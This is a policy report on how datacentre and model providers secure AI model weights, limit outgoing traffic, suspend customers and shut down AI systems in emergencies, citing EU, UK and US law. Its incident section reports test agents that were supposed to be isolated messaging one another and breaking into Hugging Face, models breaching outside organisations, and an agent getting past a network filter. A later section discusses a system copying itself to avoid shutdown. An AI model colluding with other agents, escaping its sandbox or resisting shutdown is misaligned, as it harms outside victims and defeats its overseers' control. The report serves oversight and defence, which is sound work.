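Rahman and Tajdari's program estimates the probability that a chip is being used for training, and whoever runs the program chooses how high that probability must be to raise a flag. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms to avoid missing any runs. A cloud company would probably rather miss a few runs than question many good customers. A law that requires classification should therefore specify which kind of error matters more, or each provider will decide in its own interest.

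Heim and colleagues suggest using the classifier only as a check. The provider lists which of its combinations of chips and networks could train one of the most advanced models, and runs a KYC check on anyone who wants to use them. The classifier then compares the readings with the customer's stated purpose, and a person follows up any case that remains unclear. With about 60 large jobs a year, a provider could telephone every customer and use the classifier to help decide whose answers to examine more closely.

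Filtering by size works only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same customer. A customer that divides 32,500 chips among ten accounts appears in the records as ten customers with 3,250 chips each, and all ten might fall below the threshold. The provider therefore needs the ownership records from its KYC checks before it applies the filter.

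## Securing the facility, the network and the model weights

Customer checks and compute accounting help a datacentre provider track companies that rent large amounts of computing. They help little once somebody has stolen a finished model, because the thief can run it without training anything. A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could hold it. A size threshold would not catch an order that small.

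### What a thief gains

Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights inside a chip's memory, notes that a thief could reuse, fine-tune or sell access to a stolen model at very little cost.

Theft of a model's weights is a safety problem because the model provider loses control of the stolen copy. The provider can no longer watch for misuse, close accounts or replace a faulty version when the copy is on someone else's machines, and the thief may be able to train away the model's refusals. A stolen model is therefore as hard to control as an open-weight one, and the public may not know that somebody has it.

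Running a model for customers exposes the weights more than training does. According to *CloakLM*, developers tend to train on uniform, purpose-built clusters but serve finished models from rented chips and shared datacentres in many places. Each location needs a copy of the weights, so each adds a building, a staff and a network to secure.

### Buildings, staff and hardware

The datacentre provider is responsible for controlling physical access. The owner of the building manages the guards, locks, cameras and visitor records, and a GPU cloud that leases space there also has to secure its own rooms. A model provider can inspect these arrangements or choose another building, but it can't operate them.

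An intruder could steal information without removing any hardware, either by attaching a device to a server to copy data or by placing a sensor near a cable to pick up signals that reveal what a chip is doing. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against such signal leaks except at classified sites.

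Datacentre providers and model providers must both vet their staff. A datacentre technician has physical access to the machines, but a model provider's researchers may be able to open the weights directly. In the 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of a project on AI datacentre security said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A datacentre's security can't protect those copies, however good it is. Both kinds of company can also limit how many people have access and require two people to approve sensitive actions.

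Whoever buys the machines is mainly responsible for the hardware supply. The buyer is the GPU cloud or large cloud when the model provider rents, and the model provider when it installs its own servers in a colocation building. The buyer needs to know that nobody altered a component or its built-in software on the way from the factory.

One safeguard is secure boot, in which each piece of start-up software checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next piece before running it. Secure boot can catch altered software, but it is much less effective against a chip that someone has physically modified. The European standards body ETSI includes support for secure boot in its specification for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The specification also bans remote access to the accounts that have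 full control of a machine.

### Other tenants and encryption keys

A cloud provider must stop each customer from reaching another's memory, storage or network traffic, and must clear a chip's memory before giving the chip to someone new. Colocation buildings separate customers mostly with locked cages and separate cables. A model provider can lower the risk from other customers by renting whole machines, but it still relies on the cloud provider to wipe them between rentals.

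Control of encryption keys should rest mainly with the model provider. Holding the keys protects its stored weights if someone steals a disk, but an intruder could wait until the machine decrypts the weights or trick the key server into releasing the key. The datacentre provider can help by offering confidential computing. The model provider must still decide which programs and employees can obtain the key, because no hardware will protect the weights if the model provider gives the key to a program an attacker controls.

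### Limits on outgoing traffic

A remote thief who gets past these protections still has to move a very large file. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, explains the principle behind limits on outgoing traffic. If only 10 gigabytes leave a datacentre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used.

Copying a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) out of the facility takes just over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the connection is capped at 1 megabit per second, it takes nearly 93 days, which gives defenders about three months to notice the theft and cut the connection before the copy is complete.

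But customers need to receive their replies. Suppose a service writes 10,000 replies at once, each at 200 characters per second. At one byte per character, that comes to 16 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could steal the model in less than six days, but customers would get no replies and would soon complain. A thief who used only 5% would need about 116 days.

Compression can help the defender, because text compresses more easily than weights do. If the service could compress its replies to an eighth of their size, it could lower the cap to 2 megabits per second, and even a thief who used all of that capacity would need 46 days to copy the weights. However, the thief might cut that time to a half or a quarter by storing each weight less precisely and accepting a somewhat worse model.

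*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a very strict limit on outgoing data. That model would send only a few bits, such as answers to yes-or-no questions, to a weaker model outside, which would write the full reply. This might suit a service that answers difficult questions in text, but would be hard to use for video generation.

The datacentre provider and the model provider must both act to make a cap on traffic leaving the place where the weights are stored work. The datacentre provider controls the connections out of the building, but only the model provider knows where the weights are and how much traffic its service needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who took over the software could not simply raise it. The companies also need a secure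 procedure for exceptions, because a developer that moves a half-trained model to another datacentre has to send out the kind of file that the cap is meant to stop.

### RAND's five security levels

All of these protections can be weak or strong, so a customer or regulator learns very little from a promise of "robust security". Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a common scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a model provider, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then judged which kinds of attacker could use each method. A system's security level (SL) depends on the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

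| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Approximate resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
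| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A model is only as secure as the least secure place that holds a copy. If a datacentre could stop a routine state operation but the model provider's offices could stop only an amateur, a state agency would attack the offices. A datacentre provider can therefore promise a security level only for its own share of the protection, not for its customer's model as a whole.

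The budgets in the table assume that people carry out most of an attack themselves, and AI is making that assumption less reliable. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The centre said the tools gave attackers no new abilities but made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. If one person with $10,000 can now do what used to take a team of ten, defences built in 2024 to stop that person may no longer be enough.

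Work on the highest level has moved from describing it to writing requirements. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, datacentre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues published the first version of their standard in May 2026. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled a talk on it for a workshop that July, describing it as an "overlay", meaning extra requirements that a datacentre adds to an existing security standard. The same session included a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

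NIST followed with its own draft guidance on AI datacentres, Special Publication 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. None of these documents is binding by itself.

Meeting SL5 will probably be expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring tools designed for office networks may not keep up with the volume of data inside an AI cluster. Stopping a cluster to investigate an alarm also wastes costly computing time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme in the United States to reach SL5.

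Even if a company's model weights were perfectly secure, its knowledge of how to build models could still be stolen. A later RAND report points out that a company can keep its weights in a few secure places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. A datacentre provider can do little to protect most of it.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act binds providers whether or not they sign.

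A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least outsiders not working for a state and insiders. That is roughly SL3, although the code does not use RAND's scale. The signatory must then:

- keep a register of the devices and places that hold the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- restrict and monitor access to them, including physical access
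- screen staff who could reach them
- have outsiders test its defences

The code exempts models less capable than an open-weight model that anyone can already download, because stealing them would add little risk.

The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents involving their models. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, they must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days.

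These commitments bind the model provider, not the datacentre provider. But a model provider that rents its machines cannot control who enters the building, so it has to pass on part of the work by contract. It might require background checks on technicians, the right to send auditors and prompt notice of any break-in. If the datacentre provider breaks these terms, the model provider can sue or leave, but the AI Office would still hold the model provider responsible under the Act. A large cloud company may also refuse to change its standard contract for a small model provider.

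### Binding security law for datacentres

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud and datacentre companies of medium size or larger to analyse their security risks and take proportionate measures. These must cover incident handling, backups and recovery, suppliers, software weaknesses, staff training, encryption, access control and secure logins. Model weights need several of the same protections.

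After a significant incident, the company must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. A 2024 EU regulation defines significant incidents, which for a datacentre include a complete loss of service, a suspected malicious breach of data and unauthorised physical access. The theft of a customer's weights from the provider's systems would therefore normally count.

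NIS2 is in force, but it applies through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024. Many were late, and in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them. A provider with sites in several countries may therefore have become subject to the same duties at different times.

The UK is still working on a similar law. It designated datacentres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, 2026, *Data centres*), but that did not bring them under its cybersecurity regulations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would do so for datacentres that can supply at least 1 megawatt to computers, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own needs (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt is enough for about 100 such servers.

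Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, would supervise the datacentres. The existing regulations already cover cloud computing services, so the bill would affect colocation landlords most. Microsoft wants Parliament to exclude datacentres that a cloud company runs only for its own cloud, because the company might otherwise have two sets of duties for the same site.

The bill's reporting timetable is similar to that of NIS2, with a first notice due within 24 hours and a report within 72 (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). Datacentres would also have to alert any customers a significant incident might affect, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. This could help a model provider, which might otherwise learn of a break-in only if the datacentre operator chose to disclose it.

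The bill went to the House of Lords in June 2026 (MLex, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*, 2026). On 24 November the Commons rejected one of the Lords' amendments by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). On 30 November the government planned to pass the bill, but it was not yet law, so datacentre providers did not have to comply with it.

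Both laws aim to keep services running and data safe. In its case for regulating datacentres, the UK government cites a hospital trust that had to spend £1.4 million after an outage disrupted patient care. If the datacentre stays online and nobody breaks into it, a model running there could give thousands of people dangerous medical advice without causing an incident the datacentre provider has to report.

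British ministers intended that limit. In February 2026 one told MPs that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government dealt with AI risks mainly at the point of use, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. Later that year, several AI companies disclosed incidents that made it harder to separate AI behaviour from cybersecurity.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the break-in. In August it reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents communicated for several days before anyone noticed, according to Mondaq's *Digital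 Explainer*.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune.

The incident prompted Anthropic, another model provider, to check its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run.

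A colocation landlord would have had almost no chance of noticing any of this, because agents that attack a website use electricity in much the same way as agents that do harmless work.

A GPU cloud could have seen the outside connections, but it probably could not have told that anything was wrong with them. AI companies often download models and data from Hugging Face, so a connection to it looks ordinary. A cap on outgoing traffic would not have helped much either, because even a limit of 1 megabit per second allows 10.8 gigabytes out in a day. That is a small part of a one-terabyte model but ample for sending commands to another computer.

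The model provider was best placed to notice. It knew that the agents were in a test, which systems they were supposed to reach, and that they should not have been talking to one another. It could also record what the agents wrote and did, information that a datacentre provider normally can't read on machines it rents out. An application provider would have had the same advantage if the agents had been part of its product.

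A datacentre provider could still have supplied a second barrier if its customer, the model provider, had asked for one. Before a risky test, the customer could list the few addresses that the machines needed to contact. The datacentre provider would block traffic to all other addresses, using controls outside the machines so that an agent could not change them, and tell the customer about every blocked attempt. This would help most against mistakes in the customer's own configuration, such as those Anthropic disclosed. It would fail if the list was wrong or an agent misused a permitted connection, and it would not suit an agent whose job was to browse the web.

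NIS2 and the UK bill would probably not have required a datacentre provider to report such an attack, because its own service would have worked normally. On 19 October the UK government proposed an amendment to its bill to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause could give ministers very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

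Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too weak. It lets the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, but it leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. But a datacentre provider that blocked an agent's attempt to reach an outside system would have early evidence of a problem and no duty under the bill to tell the government.

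## Refusing, suspending and shutting down service

Blocking an agent's connection to an outside system is a fairly mild response. A datacentre provider can also turn a customer away, limit how much the customer can rent, suspend one of the customer's services, close the account or cut the power. The harsher responses are more likely to stop a dangerous job, but they also stop more harmless work.

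| Response | Typical trigger | Speed once the provider decides | Who else suffers | Can the provider reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a customer | A failed identity check, or a planned use that breaks the rules | Immediate | Nobody yet | Yes |
| Cap the quota | Unexplained growth in use | Minutes for new orders, longer for machines already in use | The customer's users, if its service cannot grow | Yes, easily |
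| Block network access | An attack on an outside system, or a stolen account | Seconds to minutes | The customer's users | Yes, easily |
| Suspend one service | Evidence about a particular subscription | Minutes | Users of that service | Usually, if the provider keeps the data |
| Close the account | A serious or repeated breach | Minutes, or weeks if the contract requires notice | All the customer's users | Hard, once the provider deletes data or rents the machines to others |
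| Cut the power | An emergency in which other controls have failed | Seconds at a switch, longer if staff must find the right racks | Everyone on the same circuit | Power returns, but unsaved work does not |

The speeds are rough, and making the decision can take much longer than carrying it out. A sensible provider would choose the mildest response that stops the harm. If a rented machine is attacking a website, blocking its outgoing traffic ends the attack and preserves the contents of its memory for investigators, while cutting the power would erase them.

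### What acceptable-use policies prohibit

A provider's right to refuse, suspend or shut down service comes mainly from its contracts, especially its acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the service.

The general policy for all AWS (2021) services bans fraud, encouraging violence and breaking into computer systems, but does not mention AI. A separate Responsible AI Policy from AWS (2025) forbids customers from using its AI services for disinformation, for imitating people without their consent or for getting round a model's safety filters. Customers who use these services for important decisions, such as medical diagnosis or lending, must assess the risks and arrange human oversight and testing. They must also tell AWS about their intended uses if it asks. The health insurer would probably have to follow these rules if its chatbot ran on Amazon Bedrock.

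However, the AI policy applies only to AI services that AWS provides. A customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine and installs an open-weight model on it apparently has to follow only the general policy.

CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) has no AI clause, although it forbids customers to mine cryptocurrency without written permission. Its bans on fraud, malware and unauthorised access would cover some misuse of AI. CoreWeave can suspend a customer even if the violation was unintentional or the customer did not authorise it. It could therefore suspend a customer whose AI agent broke into another company's computers, even if the customer had told the agent not to.

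Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which covers colocation tenants, has no AI clause either. It prohibits hacking and anything that poses a threat to the public, and Equinix can respond to violations by suspending service or taking technical measures. If the policy conflicts with a tenant's own agreement, the agreement prevails.

None of these policies requires customers to protect a model's weights or to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. All three companies reserve the right to investigate violations, but CoreWeave and Equinix expressly decline any duty to look for them.

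Large customers can negotiate much stronger protection against being cut off. AWS's standard terms let it suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such terms. By contrast, CoreWeave agreed in its contract with OpenAI not to suspend service except in a few situations:

- a court or law enforcement order expressly requires it
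- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand
- the two companies have agreed on an outage, such as planned maintenance
- an event outside CoreWeave's control prevents it from providing the service
- OpenAI asks for the suspension

A clause on fees contains a further exception. OpenAI must follow an acceptable-use policy, but the suspension clause does not list a breach of that policy as a ground for suspension. If OpenAI wants to challenge a law enforcement or court order, CoreWeave must help. This is only one contract, but it suggests that a provider may have the least freedom to cut off the customers with the most computing power.

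### How breaches come to light

Providers seldom inspect what customers do on rented machines, so they often depend on complaints to learn of abuse. AWS has a team that investigates abuse reports and tells the person who complained when it has finished, but does not share the details. An earlier version of AWS's service terms gave customers two business days to remove prohibited content before AWS could step in. That is far too slow for an attack in progress, though it may suit a dispute over a web page.

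Police, courts and regulators can also alert a provider. Under a contract like OpenAI's, an informal police warning alone would not justify a suspension. Customers sometimes reveal a prohibited use by describing it before they start. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that AWS had turned down customers whose proposed uses would break its policy, though a dishonest customer would describe a permitted use instead.

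Automatic detection is most useful in a managed model service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that look for harmful content in prompts and replies. No one at AWS reviews the text, which protects customers' privacy but makes it harder to tell whether a classifier has made a mistake.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Press reports can give a provider information it has promised not to collect. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited such use and announced a review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from an independent technical consultancy.

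In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any of the ministry's content.

These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, with evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. Such records can show how much a customer stores and which services it buys, but not whether the files are recordings of civilians. Smith credited the Guardian with having sources who knew things Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. That obstacle would apply even if Microsoft's engineers were technically able to open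 the files.

Microsoft's response was fairly precise. It disabled specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

But Microsoft may have acted too late to stop the unit from moving the data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDFs access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian as reporting that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Freezing the storage in early August might have prevented the move, but Microsoft would have had to act on the basis of a newspaper report.

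Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry. Smith describes the decision as a company's choice about which services to offer and mentions no independent body that could have overturned it.

### Amazon and Parler

AWS had more direct evidence in January 2021, when it stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. AWS said it had repeatedly warned Parler about users' posts encouraging violence. Parler acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, and blamed the backlog on a surge of new users after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

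On 9 January AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11.59 p.m. on 10 January. Parler went offline that night and sued on 11 January, asking the court to make AWS restore service while the case continued. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) rejected that argument on 21 January. Another clause let AWS suspend or terminate service immediately on notice if Parler was in breach, and Parler had not denied being in breach. The court also found no evidence for Parler's claim that AWS had conspired with Twitter, and held that the public interest did not favour forcing AWS to host violent content.

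The court decided only whether AWS had to restore service for the time being, and it did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler had not made a free-speech claim, and the court noted that First Amendment rights apply only against the government. A regulator that ordered a cloud company to shut down a chatbot might therefore face a constitutional challenge that AWS did not.

AWS's suspension was much less precise than Microsoft's, because it took down an entire network that, by Parler's count, had 15 million accounts. Parler could have removed individual posts, but AWS had concluded that Parler had no effective way of doing so. A datacentre provider could face the same choice between suspending a whole service and leaving it running if an application provider's chatbot gives a few users instructions for violence.

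Parler could at least go to court, and it got a hearing within four days of losing service. But it waited ten days for a ruling, and by then it was relying on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones site, according to Rosenblatt (2021) in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. A start-up that depends on its chatbot for income could suffer serious losses in that time, even if it eventually won.

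### Stopping an AI system in an emergency

A ten-day argument would be useless if an AI system were acting outside its operator's control and still spreading. Neither a GPU cloud nor a landlord needs to understand the model to intervene. If the operator can identify the machines involved, a GPU cloud can cut them off from the network, stop their programs and block access to the stored weights. A landlord can cut the power to the right racks if the tenant identifies them.

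The main difficulty is that the system may also be running elsewhere. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several datacentres, as Vox points out, and a system trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to other servers it could access. Copying a large model can take only minutes, so a provider that needs an hour to find a manager with the authority to act could be too late.

Ordinary reliability software can also undo a shutdown. To survive equipment failures, a service keeps copies of its model at several sites and regularly checks that each site is responding. If a site stops responding, the software sends its traffic to the others and may start more copies there, a process called automatic failover. The software responds to a deliberate emergency shutdown in the same way as a power failure unless somebody has programmed it to distinguish the two.

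The model provider therefore has to switch off failover, cancel the passwords and keys the system could use, and tell every datacentre provider that hosts a copy. If the system has stolen computing from strangers, the model provider may not know whom to call.

Somebody must also work out whose system it is. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. OpenAI needed several days to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

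*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

### RAND's study of last resorts

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States could respond, at short notice and without other countries' help, once a catastrophic AI system had spread around the world.

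The first was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The pulse could cripple the electricity grid that people depend on, but datacentre buildings might shield the machines inside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

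Shutting down the internet would be difficult because nobody controls all of it. Even if the United States took over the 12 organisations that run the root servers for internet names, nine of which are based there, many other servers keep copies of the records, and an AI system could connect directly using numerical addresses. Cutting cables would slow traffic but not stop it, since there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, not destroy it.

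The third option was to release other AI programs to compete with the rogue system for computing power or to find and destroy it. Vermeer considered this more promising than the others, but highly speculative. A program strong enough to defeat the rogue system might itself be hard to control.

Vermeer's preliminary conclusions were that existing tools may not stop an AI system that has already spread worldwide, that governments and companies need to coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore especially important.

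The study excluded local measures such as cutting power to datacentres, so its findings don't show that they would fail. Vermeer suggests that authorities who could identify specific targets might cut power to a group of datacentres instead of using a nuclear pulse. A datacentre provider's ability to shut down machines is most useful early, while the AI system's operator can still list the places where it is running.

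### Other customers on the same machines

A shutdown can harm people who have nothing to do with the AI system, because in a large cloud a hospital's booking system or a bank's payment software may be running on the same physical computer. The provider can stop one virtual machine and leave the others running, but cutting power to the computer stops them all.

Large AI models usually run on whole machines that one customer rents, so fewer unrelated customers share the hardware. But the model may have thousands of business customers. If a hospital uses the model to summarise patients' records, shutting it down will disrupt the hospital even if the hospital's own computers are in another country.

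Whether a shutdown is justified depends on how severe and immediate the danger is, how reliable the warning is, and how many other people would lose a service they need. Blocking a test cluster's internet connection for an hour does little harm, so one credible warning may be enough. Cutting the power to a building that also serves hospitals could kill people, and would be hard to justify unless narrower measures had failed and waiting would probably be worse. Hospitals and banks can make a shutdown less harmful by keeping a backup with another provider, or at least a way of working without AI for a few days.

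### What a workable duty would specify

SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing promptly. Providers would also need other guidance, starting with what counts as an emergency. The law should name triggers that a provider can recognise without judging the model, because a term like "dangerous AI activity" would be too vague to apply. A trigger could be a court order, or a signed statement from the model provider that a system is acting outside its authorised limits and that its own controls have failed.

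The law should also specify who can make the request. The customer is the obvious first choice, and contracts like the one between CoreWeave and OpenAI already allow this. To prevent a criminal from taking down a rival's service with a forged email, each customer could name several senior employees in advance and require two of them to approve a request. The provider would then confirm the request by calling an agreed telephone number.

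A named regulator should be able to act if the customer refuses or can't be reached. It would need legal authority over the datacentre provider as well as the model provider, because a contract like OpenAI's does not let CoreWeave suspend service for a regulator without that authority. A datacentre provider acting only on its own suspicion should have a narrower power, such as a brief network block while it contacts the customer.

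A shutdown order should set one time limit for carrying it out and another for how long the shutdown lasts. For example, a GPU cloud might have 15 minutes to isolate the named machines and an hour to stop them, and the order might lapse after 72 hours unless a court renewed it. A landlord would need longer if its staff had to find and disconnect a tenant's racks by hand.

Without rehearsals, nobody will know whether these times are realistic. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers hold regular exercises, and datacentre providers should take part. In a useful drill, the companies would run a harmless program at several sites with automatic failover switched on, then check whether they could stop every copy without interrupting other customers.

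A provider that fears being sued may hesitate to cut off a customer. The law should protect it if it carries out a properly confirmed request in good faith, but not if it carelessly disconnects the wrong customer. The law should also settle who bears the financial loss. CoreWeave's contract generally cancels OpenAI's fees during a suspension, unless the suspension follows a legal order or regulator's demand that results solely from OpenAI's own breach. Without compensation, CoreWeave could lose income by obeying an order that later proved to be mistaken.

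Finally, an independent reviewer should examine the evidence within a few days, hear from the customer and be able to order the provider to restore service. Parler's case suggests that ordinary litigation is too slow for this. The reviewer should also publish how long the shutdown took and which other customers lost service, so that other providers can correct the same faults before they receive a shutdown request.

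## Duties of model and application providers compared

A datacentre provider that cuts off a customer usually relies on a contract, an export rule or a court order. Model providers also have duties under laws specific to AI, which have applied in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Application providers in the EU will have their own duties from December 2027. None of these laws applies to a company merely because it supplies buildings or chips.

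### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
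- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's structure and use. It loses the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model as posing such a risk.

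Providers of systemic-risk models must do much more. They must notify the Commission, according to its summary, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must also evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks to expose its weaknesses, and reduce any risks it poses to the EU as a whole (RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the wording). They must report serious incidents without undue delay and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice sets out detailed security commitments.

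The closest reference to a datacentre in these provisions is the phrase "physical infrastructure". The duty remains the model provider's, even if it contracts out some of the work.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duties for operators of large computing clusters. Its full text mentions cloud computing only in a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

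SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. On an ordinary reading, a GPU cloud does not train a model when its customer trains one on rented chips.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for dangerous abilities, reduce risks, secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.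 The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a short report when it releases a model. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so a start-up with revenue of $100 million faces no penalty under this clause if it fails to report an incident.

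New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds, but New York's gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

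Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office, naming their main owners and three people the office can contact. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* does not require the statement to name the datacentres a developer uses, though the office can ask for more information.

Two other clauses in the New York law could matter to datacentre providers. One covers models that developers build, release or operate even partly in New York, so a developer based elsewhere might come under the law by running its model in a New York datacentre. The datacentre provider would still have no duties. The other clause does not stop developers from arguing that somebody else was responsible for a harm, so a developer could blame a datacentre provider whose poor security let a thief reach the model's weights.

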